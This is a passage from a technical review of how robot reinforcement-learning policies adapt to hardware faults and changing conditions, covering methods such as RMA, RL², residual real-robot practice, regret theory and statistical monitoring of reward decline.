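| Cassie, flat ground (return) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Cassie, rough ground (return) | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Go2, flat ground (return) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
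| Robot arm, picking up objects (success) | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

On its own, exposure to faults helped only slightly in most of these tasks and may have hurt in one. Adding the health estimates helped in all of them, by a large margin on the legged robots. This fits the argument for adaptation, since a policy that has to suit every combination of weak joints can't shift work onto the healthy ones.

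The comparison doesn't show that explicit health estimates are necessary. The policy without them also lost the 10-step history that HealthNet uses, so a general-purpose memory might have produced some of the same gain. A separate comparison provides some evidence that estimating each joint's health matters, since replacing those estimates with one overall health score reduced performance to 82% of the full method's. All the tests were in simulation, and in the main ones the faults didn't change during an episode.

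In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) obtained good results without giving the policy any estimate of thruster faults. Their simulated platform has eight thrusters and must move to a target position and stay there. In training, up to four thrusters lose power, stop working or jam open.

They trained a policy together with a critic, a second network that estimates how well the policy is doing and is used only in training. The critic received the true condition of every thruster, while the policy received only ordinary readings such as position and speed. With the thruster data, the critic could distinguish poor results caused by bad actions from those caused by difficult faults, and so give the policy more useful feedback.

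| Does the policy have memory? | What receives the true faults? | Success with four faulty thrusters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing | At most 4.0% |
| No | Critic | 66.4% |
| Yes | Critic | 70.2% |
| Yes | Critic and policy | 82.4% |

The second row is the best evidence here that a policy does not have to identify its environment. A policy with no memory succeeded in two-thirds of attempts, and adding memory raised that by less than four percentage points. Ordinary feedback probably explains much of this. If a thruster fails and the platform drifts left, the policy can use the changed position and speed to push it back without knowing what caused the drift.

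A single robust response can be nearly as good as one informed by the true faults when the faults are mild, but much worse when they are severe. When the faulty thrusters had lost only some of their power, the policy with memory succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the one that received the true faults. When all four faulty thrusters were completely dead, the rates were 52.2% and 80.1%.

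These results also come only from simulation, and Castan and Olivarez-Mendez did not test beyond the four simultaneous faults they had trained for. Another baseline, with neither memory nor an informed critic, succeeded 4.8% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because their descriptions conflict on whether the baseline was trained with faults.

Changing a robot's body can provide robustness that training didn't. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation* (Hughes, 2026) describes a policy trained in simulation with domain randomization to pick up objects using a rigid gripper. When the real table was raised by 6 mm, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts with the rigid gripper, and the safety system stopped it in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper and the same policy, the robot lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts, and safety stops fell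 to 16.7%.

The raised table shows that domain randomization can leave a policy vulnerable to a change of a few millimetres. The flexible gripper also differed from the simulated robot, but this difference helped because the gripper could bend when the hand came down too far. It required neither memory nor an estimate of the table's height. But a soft gripper doesn't correct for a dirty camera or a table that is 20 cm too high. The percentages are consistent with as few as 30 attempts per gripper, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

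### Whether broad training with memory is enough

Engineers could combine robustness training with adaptation by randomizing every condition they can think of and giving the policy a memory. The policy could then infer its current conditions and adjust its behaviour while its weights stay frozen. Systems such as RMA, a method for legged robots, already use recent history in this way.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) provides the theory behind this proposal. It defines the gap between the best policy under domain randomization and the best policy for the real environment as the difference in their returns. The domain randomization policy can use its whole history.

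Part of their proof is simple. Suppose there are M possible environments, and *some* policy has a gap of at most C in each. Its gaps then add up to at most MC. The policy with the best average return has the smallest total gap, so its total is also at most MC. Since no gap can be negative, its gap in the real environment is at most MC too. Chen and colleagues then construct a policy that explores and learns about its environment as it acts, and show that its C is small.

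They conclude that over H steps, the gap grows roughly in proportion to √H, so making a task four times as long only doubles the bound and halves the loss per step. In the worst case, a policy without memory can have a gap proportional to H, so it keeps losing reward at the same rate.

This is a strong result, and it does weaken the case against robustness training. A memory can make a wide set much less costly, because the policy doesn't have to behave as if the worst condition were always present. In the gait example, it could use the fast gait on a new robot and the shuffle on a badly worn one. But the result depends on several conditions:

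| Condition | What can go wrong after deployment |
|---|---|
| The real environment is in the set | The simulator may lack the relevant effect, such as springy joints |
| The environment stays the same during an episode | A part may break partway through |
| The agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time | The robot may fall and damage itself |
| Training finds the best policy | Training may find a much worse one |

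If the set is infinite, as it usually is when friction or strength can take any value in a range, the real environment must also be close to environments that training samples reasonably often. A larger set weakens the guarantee. When the environments are clearly distinguishable, the bound grows roughly with the cube of their number, so doubling the number makes the bound about eight times as large.

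Hardware wears slowly, so it is often reasonable to assume that the environment stays almost the same during one short run. A policy can still succeed after a sudden break. When Castan and Olivarez-Mendez introduced four faults a quarter of the way through a run, their policy with memory succeeded 64.7% of the time, compared with 70.2% when the faults were present from the start.

The third condition is harder to meet, and Chen and colleagues show that without it the gap can again be proportional to H. A robot that has to try an action to learn about its environment may not survive the trial. If it tests a floor by walking on it and falls through, it can't go back and choose another route.

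The thruster results show that the fourth condition can fail too. With an ordinary critic, policies with memory succeeded at most 4% of the time. One of them had the same type and size of memory as the policy that reached 70.2%, so the network was capable of a much better policy, but training didn't find it. Better training methods could solve this problem, as the informed critic largely did.

Better training doesn't help if the training environments don't include the real one. Even with a recurrent memory, Cha and colleagues' domain-randomized policies fell on the gym mat. Their random torque networks worked there, so a broader set of training environments can help. But this success doesn't extend to changes that don't act through the joints and body, such as a crooked camera. Wibowo and colleagues recommend that researchers who claim robustness name the components and changes they tested.

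The designers could train the robot on every motor strength down to zero, so that a weakened motor would never take it outside the training range. Other changes could still take it outside the conditions it trained on. Zhang and colleagues list locked joints, delayed responses and combined sensor and motor faults as future work.

A policy's estimate of its own condition may not reveal such faults. HealthNet always outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each joint, so a joint that responds late can register only as some degree of weakness, and the estimate may look ordinary. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also trained a version of their policy with a readable estimate of its faults, but its success rate was 11 percentage points lower. That estimate covers only thrusters that are weak, dead or jammed open, so it cannot represent any other kind of fault.

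## Adapting while deployed

A policy can adapt while it runs even if its weights stay frozen. For example, a policy with memory can respond to how the robot has just moved, and TeAR uses motor readings to correct a frozen policy's commands. These adjustments can be very fast, but they are limited to the kinds that the original training prepared. Other systems keep updating the weights after deployment, which can produce responses that the original training never covered. However, this requires a learning signal and time to practise, and it can make the policy worse.

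### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*) for the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. The robot had to adjust to oil, mud or a heavy load before it fell over. Collecting even three to five minutes of walking data on a new surface might be infeasible, because a robot that can't yet walk there would keep falling and damage itself. The team therefore trained both the walking and the adaptation in simulation.

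In the first phase of training, the simulator provides privileged information, which the real robot cannot measure directly. It consists of 17 numbers: three for the mass and position of the load, 12 for motor strength, one for friction and one for terrain height. A small network, the encoder, compresses them into eight numbers called the extrinsics. The policy receives these along with the robot's state and its own previous action, and outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the extrinsics come to represent whatever helps the robot walk.

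The second phase trains a network, called the adaptation module, to replace the privileged information. It estimates the extrinsics from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is possible because joints rarely move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load, the friction and the motors. The simulator can supply the correct extrinsics, so the module is trained with supervised learning to reduce the squared error of its estimates.

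Kumar and colleagues trained the module while the simulated robot walked with the module's own estimates, which were poor at first, and used the correct extrinsics as training targets. If the robot had always walked with the correct extrinsics, the training data would have included only good walking, and the module might have failed as soon as the robot stumbled. DAgger uses the same idea, with an expert labeling the states that the learner reached.

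On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate ten times a second. No weights change.

The simulated tests used a slightly wider range of conditions than training. For example, the load could reach 7 kg instead of 6, and motor strength could fall to 88% instead of 90%. The simulator also redrew the conditions about once a second, compared with once every 2.5 seconds in training.

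| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Policy receives the true extrinsics | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization, no extrinsics | 62.4% |
| Module estimates the 17 physical quantities instead | 56.5% |
| RMA's policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Extrinsics optimized on 40,000 samples from the test environment | 41.7% |

RMA closed about 80% of the gap between domain randomization and a policy that knew the true extrinsics. Estimating the physical quantities themselves did worse than estimating nothing. One likely reason is that different causes can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. RMA doesn't need to tell them apart if they require the same action. The method in the last row adapts from recorded attempts, and conditions changed faster than it could learn.

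The real A1 crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90% of attempts. In one of these runs, two of the estimated extrinsics changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed after it recovered its gait. The robot also carried loads of up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest in training, and walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts despite never training on stairs. The indoor results come from only five trials per condition, but they suggest that the robot can handle a condition it never trained on if that condition affects its movement in a familiar way. The robot sometimes failed when it met a sudden drop on stairs or when obstructions caught several of its legs.

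### A memory trained by reward

RMA's designers chose what the robot should estimate. In the earlier *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the policy learns what to estimate during training. It is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. At every step the network receives the observation, its previous action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode.

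Training consists of many trials. In each, the simulator draws an environment from a chosen family, and the agent plays several episodes in it. The hidden state carries over between episodes but not between trials. Because the training algorithm raises the total reward for the trial, it favours a policy that explores early and then uses what it found. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. The fast adaptation still works when the weights are frozen.

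Duan and colleagues tested the method in mazes with a hidden target. On its successful runs, the agent took an average of 52 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it had learned to use its earlier visit. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again.

RL² can adapt to a new goal because the reward is one of its inputs, and it can learn to search for information deliberately, whereas RMA uses only information from ordinary walking. But RL² needs a reward signal after deployment, which RMA does not, and it is harder to train because no simulator supplies the correct values for its hidden state. In a game with 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, the RL² policy earned 439 points on average, while the Gittins index, a hand-designed strategy, earned 464. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins strategy, it performed as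 well as the original strategy, so the network had enough capacity and reinforcement learning had failed to find the better policy. The same thing happened with some of the thruster policies described earlier.

### Faults outside the training family

Both methods learn their responses from their training environments. Duan and colleagues trained an agent on 5-by-5 mazes and tested it on 9-by-9 mazes as well. The agent's second trip was no longer than its first in 92% of the small mazes, but in only 71% of the large ones. It still found the target in about 97% of the large mazes, so it had kept most of its ability to navigate but was less able to benefit from its first trip.

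Adapting can be worse than not adapting when the fault is of a kind the adapter wasn't trained on. The simple robot arm described earlier starts 100 mm from its target, covers half the remaining distance at each step and must be within 5 mm after five steps. Suppose it now has an adapter trained only on weak motors. After each step, the adapter estimates the motor's strength by dividing the distance the arm moved by the distance commanded. It limits this estimate to its training range, 50% to 100%, and divides the next command by it.

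| Fault | Final distance, no adapter | Final distance, with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 mm | 3.1 mm |
| Motor delivers 80% of each movement | 7.8 mm | 3.8 mm |
| Each command takes effect one step late | 25 mm, on the far side | 75 mm, on the far side |
| Sensor reads 6 mm too low | 8.9 mm | 8.9 mm |

The adapter compensates for the weak motor well enough for the arm to succeed. With a delay, the arm doesn't move on the first step, so the adapter estimates that the motor is as weak as possible and doubles the next command. That command arrives late and carries the arm far past the target. The biased sensor has no effect on the adapter, because subtracting one reading from the next cancels the error.

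Giving the adapter a longer memory and training it on delays could solve this problem, but not other faults left out of training. Learning after deployment could deal with those faults, provided the robot can measure whether its new behaviour is better.

### Learning from reward on real robots

The most direct signal for adaptation is the reward. Three recent systems have used task outcomes to improve policies on real robot arms, starting from policies trained mainly on human demonstrations. The results are relevant to any frozen policy, however it was trained, because they show how further practice can improve a policy after deployment. They are weaker evidence about recovery from wear or sudden change, since the experimenters mostly worked on existing weaknesses instead of introducing new faults.

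Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, concentrate practice on the parts of a long task that fail. If nine stages each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds 46% of the time. Raising the weak stage to 90% raises the whole task to 82%, while further practice on the other stages would achieve little.

The PARTS system leaves a large vision-language-action model frozen and trains a small extra policy for each weak stage of a task. This residual policy adds a limited correction to the frozen model's command, often in only a few dimensions, such as how far the gripper closes. A program checks whether the stage succeeded and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the robot can learn from a good insertion even if it later fails the task.

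| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug a cable and plug it in elsewhere (success) | 50% | 95% |
| Put two earbuds in their case and close it (success) | 10% | 40% |
| Sort ten LEGO bricks (share sorted in time) | 54% | 82% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts. For the two tasks on their two-armed robot, Su and colleagues report an average of earbud success and the share of bricks sorted, which was 32% before and 61% after. The earbud figures follow from that average. The difference between two and eight successes with the earbuds is suggestive, while the difference between ten and 19 with the cable is strong evidence.

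The LEGO task comes closest to a test of distribution shift. The demonstrations had used larger bricks, so the gripper often did not close far enough to hold the new ones. The improvement after 17 minutes of practice came from correcting the gripper alone.

In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to automate practice, which normally requires someone to put the objects back after each attempt. Their system, FIND, chooses a task that can be done with the objects as the last attempt left them. Its eight tasks form reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, and it more often selects tasks with a low success rate over their last 20 attempts. A vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded by comparing photographs taken before and after it.

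FIND also trains a residual policy on top of a frozen model. A critic estimates the values of the original and corrected commands, and the robot uses the correction only if the predicted gain is large enough. Average success, judged by humans, rose from 55% to 71.9% over five training runs. Removing either this check or the preference for weak tasks made the improvement much smaller.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools attempts from up to 96 robots. Unlike the other two methods, its method uses no reinforcement-learning update. It takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of a failed attempt, finds similar moments in successful attempts by any robot, and trains the shared policy more often on the actions taken at those moments. Success at packaging phones rose from 95 to 118 of 120 attempts (79.2% to 98.3%). The test robots had contributed no training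 data, so the improvement was not limited to the robots that had.

This kind of fleet learning suits changes that some robots already handle. If every robot fails on new packaging, there are no successful attempts to imitate. A policy shared with undamaged robots is also a poor fit for a robot with a worn joint, unless the policy can infer which robot it is controlling.

### Missing reward, false reward and dangerous practice

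All three systems depended on someone or something to judge success. Operators labelled every outcome in the fleet experiment. In the earbud task, a human had to check the automatic labels because an earbud resting on the case looks like one that is properly seated.

Random labelling errors do limited harm. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and the judge accepts a share f of failures and rejects a share m of successes. The average reward is then

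f + p(1 − f − m)

As long as f and m add up to less than 1 and are the same for every policy, a better policy still earns more reward. Learning is slower but still moves toward better policies.

Errors that depend on behaviour are more serious. Suppose one policy seats the earbud in 50% of attempts and drops it in the rest, and the judge scores both outcomes correctly. Another policy never seats the earbud but leaves it resting on the case in 90% of attempts, and the judge accepts 60% of those as successes. The second policy's average reward is 0.54 and the first's is 0.50, so training would favour the policy that never succeeds.

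Fang and colleagues compared five vision-language models with human labels on 100 pairs of photographs. Each model was right on at least 95 pairs, and the system used the one that made no errors as its judge. This is good evidence that the judge rarely makes random mistakes. It doesn't show how the judge would perform on new kinds of failure that might emerge during training, although in their experiment the judge's final success rate, 70.4%, was close to the human one.

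Practice can also cause damage, because a robot must sometimes try actions whose results are uncertain. In a six-hour run of FIND with 456 attempts, a human had to restore the scene 30 times: 21 times because an object fell into an awkward position, seven times because objects became hard to separate, and twice because an object left the robot's reach. These mistakes involved cubes and a mug and did little harm, but a robot practising near a staircase or with hot liquid could do lasting harm in one attempt.

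Limiting the size of the corrections reduces this risk, but also restricts what the robot can learn. If PARTS is allowed to change only how far the gripper closes, it cannot correct a bad approach to the object.

### Learning when nobody supplies a reward

An agent can sometimes create a training signal from its own experience. In 2020, Hansen and colleagues did this for policies that act on camera images. Their network processes each image in shared layers that feed two branches. One branch chooses the action, and the other predicts which action the agent took between two successive images. The agent has a record of that action, so it can check the prediction without human help. After deployment, it uses the prediction errors to update the shared layers while the action branch stays fixed.

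"Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment" reports better generalization in 31 of 36 test environments. The method could plausibly help when lighting or background changes, since layers that can again detect movement will probably also help the action branch. But better predictions don't guarantee better actions. A robot could predict its own movements perfectly while driving to the wrong place, and the predictions contain no information about a changed goal.

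*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement within a group of networks as the signal for adapting. Each network receives a different random selection of the robot's sensor readings. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it are unaffected at first and may be able to guide the others.

Each network outputs an action and a variance, which expresses its uncertainty. The system combines them one at a time:

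k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σ²)
new action = old combined action + k × (this network's action − old combined action)

Here σ̄² is the variance of the combination so far and σ² is that of the next network. If the combination has an action of 0.2 and a variance of 1, and the next network has an action of 0.8 and a variance of 4, then k is 0.2 and the combined action moves only to 0.32. The final combination controls the robot and is also the training target for every network. Training happens after every step and is strongest for the least certain networks.

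The experiments used simulated bodies and networks trained to imitate a PPO policy. In the first test, the reading for one leg's angle on a four-legged body called Ant had a constant error of 0.1. All the ensembles lost their ability to walk. Those whose networks received 50% or 70% of the readings recovered close to their original performance over 100 episodes, but the ensemble whose networks received all the readings did not.

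Lemmel and colleagues repeated the test with the learning rate set to zero, which kept each ensemble intact but stopped its weights from changing. None of the ensembles recovered, which shows that combining the masked ensembles' outputs was not enough to tolerate the fault and that the weight updates produced the earlier recovery.

Results were weaker when a sensor failed completely and reported zero. Learning improved performance considerably over the control, but recovery was only partial. In a third test, on the two-legged HalfCheetah, noise in two readings gradually increased, and an ensemble that kept learning travelled farther before it collapsed.

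These results are promising, but the sensor-shift test used only three random seeds per ensemble. The method also relies on the unaffected networks to steer the combined action, and Lemmel and colleagues did not test several faults at once. If each network receives half the readings, it has a 50% chance of avoiding a single failed sensor but only a 6% chance of avoiding four failed sensors. With ten networks, there is about a 52% chance that every network uses at least one failed sensor. The combined action may then be wrong, and training would move every network towards it.

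### Re-estimating the dynamics

An agent can also update a model of how its actions affect the world and use the model to plan. Updating the model needs no new reward labels if the goal is already known, because the agent can check the model's prediction after every action.

For the simple robot arm, the model could be

movement = a × (current command) + b × (previous command)

A healthy arm has a = 1 and b = 0. If commands take effect one step late, the arm doesn't move on the first step, so a = 0. On the second step it makes the movement commanded on the first, so b = 1. Using these values, the controller predicts that the second command, which has yet to take effect, will bring the arm to the target, so it sends nothing more. The arm stops at 0 mm, whereas with the adapter that modeled only weak motors it ended 75 mm past the target.

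The model cannot represent a biased sensor, so that fault would still make the arm stop 6 mm short. Fitting the model also requires varied data. If the arm had repeated the same command at every step, a = 1 with b = 0 would fit most of its movements just as well as a = 0 with b = 1. The agent may therefore have to vary its actions to learn about itself, which brings back the risks of exploration.

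Real measurements are noisy, so the agent has to average over many steps to estimate the motor's strength. If the motor is weakening, the oldest measurements come from when it was stronger, which makes the estimate out of date. Averaging over fewer steps makes the estimate more current but noisier.

### What theory offers

The theory of learning in changing environments deals with the same trade-off. It usually measures performance by dynamic regret, the total difference between the reward of the best policy *for each round* and the reward the algorithm earned:

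dynamic regret = Σ [ best expected reward in round t − algorithm's expected reward in round t ]

Suppose one route earns the cleaning robot 1 point a day for 100 days and nothing for the next 100, while a second route does the reverse. A robot that always takes the first route earns 100 points, the most it can earn without switching. Its dynamic regret is still 100, because switching routes after day 100 would have earned 200 points.

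No algorithm can do well if the best choice changes unpredictably every day, so guarantees depend on how much the environment changes. This can be measured by the number of changes, L, or by their total size, Δ. A limit on Δ is called a variation budget. A motor that weakens slightly every day changes many times but may use little of the budget.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, prove that their method's dynamic regret over T rounds is at most about

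min{ √(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) }

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Both terms follow from the cost of learning. In a stable environment, a good algorithm loses a total of about √n while learning over n rounds. If L sudden changes divide the T rounds into stretches of about T/L, the algorithm loses √(T/L) in each one, and L × √(T/L) equals √(LT).

Suppose the environment changes gradually, by a total of Δ over T rounds, and the algorithm starts afresh every w rounds. It loses about √w in reward while learning in each of the T/w blocks, or T/√w in total. Its knowledge also goes out of date within each block, which loses up to about wΔ in reward over all blocks. Longer blocks reduce the first loss but increase the second. The two are equal when w = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and the total loss is then about Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3).

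With rewards between 0 and 1 and constants ignored, a million rounds give these results:

| Type of change | Bound on total loss | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Four sudden changes | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| Slow drift with a total size of 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

For the slow drift, the best block length is 10,000 rounds, but an engineer would have to know Δ in advance to choose it. Wei and Luo's method doesn't require L or Δ as an input. It runs copies of an existing learning algorithm over several time scales, tests whether their rewards are consistent with an unchanged environment, and restarts when a test fails.

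If the environment keeps drifting at the same rate, Δ and the bound both grow in proportion to T. In the example, the guarantee would allow a loss of 0.01 per round for as long as the drift continued.

The guarantee is more useful for a recommendation system than for a robot. Each restart discards what the algorithm has learned and makes it explore again, and a fall down the stairs counts only as a round with low reward. The method also needs access to the reward and a base algorithm with a suitable guarantee. The deep-learning methods used on most robots lack such a guarantee, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

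### Recovery in a small grid world

Wibowo and colleagues tested three such methods, DQN, PPO and A2C, in their grid world, where an agent has to reach a target among ten obstacles. They changed each of the five factors separately and gave the agents 150 episodes to recover.

They measure immediate impact as the success rate just after the change minus the rate just before it, which shows how well the old policy copes before any new learning. Recovery time runs from the change until the success rate, having passed its lowest point, reaches 90%. It counts as zero if the agent never fell below its earlier average or stayed above 90%, and as the full 150 episodes if the agent needed to recover but did not reach 90%.

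They then combine several measures into one score between 0 and 1:

score = √(F × E) / [1 + (R/150) × (1 − G) × (1 − E)]

E is the success rate at the end, G is the rise in success rate from its lowest point to the end, and R is the recovery time. F is the average success rate after the change, moved partway towards the average before the change.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles start to move (dynamics) | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
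| View slips by one cell along each axis (observation) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom (starting state) | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Software rounds the action scores (implementation) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Hitting obstacles costs less and moving costs more (reward) | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

DQN recovered better from changed dynamics than from any other change, but they were also the change that harmed PPO most. No method scored highest on every change. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but DQN had a large lead over PPO when the obstacles moved.

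The success rate is an average over the previous 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 0.02. When the starting position changed, DQN's immediate impact was −0.020. This small fall is the largest possible, and it means that the first episode after the change failed in all five runs. Immediate impact would be more informative if it were measured over many test episodes with learning switched off.

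Average recovery time is misleading on its own. After the obstacles began to move, it was 84 episodes for PPO and 91 for DQN, although PPO finished with a success rate of 40% and DQN with 91%. This is partly because a run's recovery time counts as zero if the run never falls below its earlier average, however low that average was. The combined score, F, also favors agents that did well before the change. After DQN's view slipped, for example, its 44% success rate is counted as 64% in F.

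### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Further training can damage skills a policy already has. Su and colleagues compared PARTS with EXPO-FT, a method that also updates the large model. With the same amount of robot practice and no human corrections, EXPO-FT performed worse than the original policy and sometimes failed at steps the original policy had done reliably, such as unplugging the cable. They suggest that rewards for the whole task were too sparse to guide changes to the whole model. PARTS and FIND avoid this damage by keeping the original model's weights frozen.

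Forgetting also matters when earlier conditions return. Suppose a robot needs a steering gain of 1 on tiles and 2 on carpet, and each hour of practice removes 10% of the remaining error. After 20 hours on carpet, its gain has risen from 1 to 1.88, so it has to relearn the old value when it returns to the tiles. The robot could retain both responses by using memory to infer the floor type, or by keeping a separate policy for each floor.

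Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by training networks on a long series of image-classification tasks, each with two new categories. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. In reinforcement learning, they found that PPO's performance also deteriorated as they repeatedly changed the friction under a simulated four-legged robot.

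Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a very small share of the network's least useful units to fresh random values. In their experiments, the network kept its ability to learn. The resets also change the policy after launch, though the units chosen contribute little to the current output.

The recent robot experiments were too short to rule out a loss of plasticity. PARTS practised for tens of minutes per task, and FIND's representative run lasted six hours. A robot that learns over several years of service could face far more changes than either.

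### Testing a policy that keeps changing

Safety test results may no longer apply if the policy's weights change after the test, even if the average success rate has improved. A test before launch could not have revealed a regression like EXPO-FT's lost ability to unplug a cable.

Repeating the test for every update can be impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has less than one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours of operation without one. A fleet of 96 robots could do this in about 31 hours. If the policy changed every two hours, as Cursor's code-completion policy does, there would be about 15 newer versions by the time the test finished.

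Limiting the size of each correction makes the changes easier to assess, but it doesn't limit where the robot can end up. At 30 commands a second, a correction of 1 mm per command can move an arm 30 cm in ten seconds if every correction points the same way and the frozen model doesn't counteract them. Engineers would need to test the model and the corrections together or set separate limits on position, speed and force.

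A policy with frozen weights and a memory, such as RMA, is easier to test because the rule that turns its history into actions stays the same. But its behaviour still depends on that history, so a test on dry ground with a light load shows little about how the robot will walk after half a second of slipping. If the policy adapts well to a worn motor, the robot's owner may also not notice the wear.

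Engineers can also let a policy learn for a limited period and then freeze it again. In Su and colleagues' experiments, an operator chose a version of each retrained residual policy, and the final tests used fixed weights. The test results therefore apply to the policy that will run, but that policy cannot learn to correct new faults until the next round of training.

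## Monitoring rewards with few assumptions

A frozen policy cannot adapt when its performance declines, so someone has to notice the decline. The reward is the most direct evidence. A monitor that uses only rewards needs no model of the robot or its surroundings and does not change the policy, but it has to distinguish a real decline from random variation. It may also check thousands of times, and each check is another chance of a false alarm.

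In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) developed a test for this situation. They assume that the policy works in episodes, such as one cleaning round per night, and that its owner has recorded the rewards from many normal episodes as reference data. They also assume that, until something changes, new episodes are independent of one another and follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.

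The monitoring method assumes very little about rewards within an episode. Average rewards may differ from step to step, and a lucky start may affect every later reward. The rewards also don't need the Markov property, under which the future depends on the past only through the current state. Many standard tests assume independent rewards, which is unrealistic here. In the HalfCheetah simulator, a trained policy's rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps.

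### Giving noisy rewards less weight

The obvious test adds up each episode's rewards and raises an alarm if the totals are too low. Greenberg and Mannor use a weighted total instead:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with w = C⁻¹**1**

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and **1** is a column of ones. C is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of the reward at each step and a measure of how the rewards at each pair of steps vary together. C is estimated from the reference data. If the rewards at different steps are independent, each weight is 1 divided by that step's variance.

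Suppose an episode has two independent, normally distributed rewards with variances of 1 and 9, and a fault lowers the mean of each reward by 1 point. The table shows how many episodes a test needs to detect the fault 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That number is proportional to the variance divided by the squared drop.

| What the test adds up | Drop per episode | Variance | Drop² / variance | Episodes needed |
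|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards equally | 2 | 10 | 0.40 | 28 |
| First reward only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 11 |
| First reward plus 1/9 of the second | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 10 |

The plain total needs about 2.8 times as many episodes as inverse-variance weighting. Even ignoring the second reward works much better than counting it in full. Greenberg and Mannor saw the same effect in HalfCheetah, where the noisiest rewards come late in the episode. In some scenarios, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with ten complete episodes of 1,000 steps.

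Correlation between rewards can make a weight negative. If the two rewards in the example have a correlation of 0.6, the weights become 1.25 and −0.14. When the second reward is unusually high, noise has probably raised the first too, so subtracting a little of the second removes some of that noise. But a fault that lowers only the second reward would then raise the score and make an alarm less likely.

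Greenberg and Mannor proved that no test is more powerful than theirs at the same false-alarm rate if the rewards are jointly normal and the fault lowers every step's reward equally. Without normality, the weighted test still does at least as well as the plain mean when it can draw on many episodes. The ratio of episodes needed is

G² = (**1**ᵀC⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀC**1**) / T²

where T is the number of steps in an episode. In the independent example, this is (10/9 × 10)/4 = 2.8. If the plain mean would detect some small decline half the time, the weighted test would detect it 86% of the time.

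### Declines that affect only some steps

A heavier robot might lose reward only while accelerating. For such cases, Greenberg and Mannor assume that the fault lowers the rewards at an unknown subset of steps, which makes up a share p of the episode. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so their partial test subtracts the usual average from each reward, multiplies the resulting list by C⁻¹, and adds up only the lowest share p of the values. For small declines, this is close to the best possible test.

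In the independent example, suppose the first reward is 0.5 above its average and the second is 6 below. Dividing these deviations by the variances gives 0.5 and −0.67. The full weighted score is their sum, −0.17, which looks unremarkable, but a partial test with p at one half keeps only the lower value, −0.67. In their experiments, Greenberg and Mannor set p to 0.9, which discards the most favourable tenth of the steps.

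### A threshold for thousands of checks

A test with a 5% false-alarm probability is of little use if it runs thousands of times. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor tested 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, each time checking both the last five episodes and the last 50, for a total of 4,000 checks. Dividing the 5% by 4,000 would keep the overall false-alarm probability within 5%, but it would be much too strict because successive checks share most of their data and tend to raise false alarms together.

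Their solution, called BFAR, finds the threshold by simulation. It draws whole episodes at random from the reference data and joins them into an artificial healthy run. Using whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one. Every scheduled check is then carried out on this run. Each check gives a p-value, the probability that a healthy policy would score at least as badly, and BFAR records the smallest. After many such runs, it sets the threshold so that the smallest p-value falls below it in 5% of them.

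The 5% limit applies to a fixed period, here 50 episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64% if the 20 periods were independent.

### Results in three simulators

Greenberg and Mannor trained one policy to keep a pendulum upright, one to run in HalfCheetah and one to walk as a simulated humanoid. They froze the policies, changed the conditions and ran each test 100 times per scenario. False-alarm rates were close to the intended 5%, although 100 runs are too few to distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 3% or 8%.

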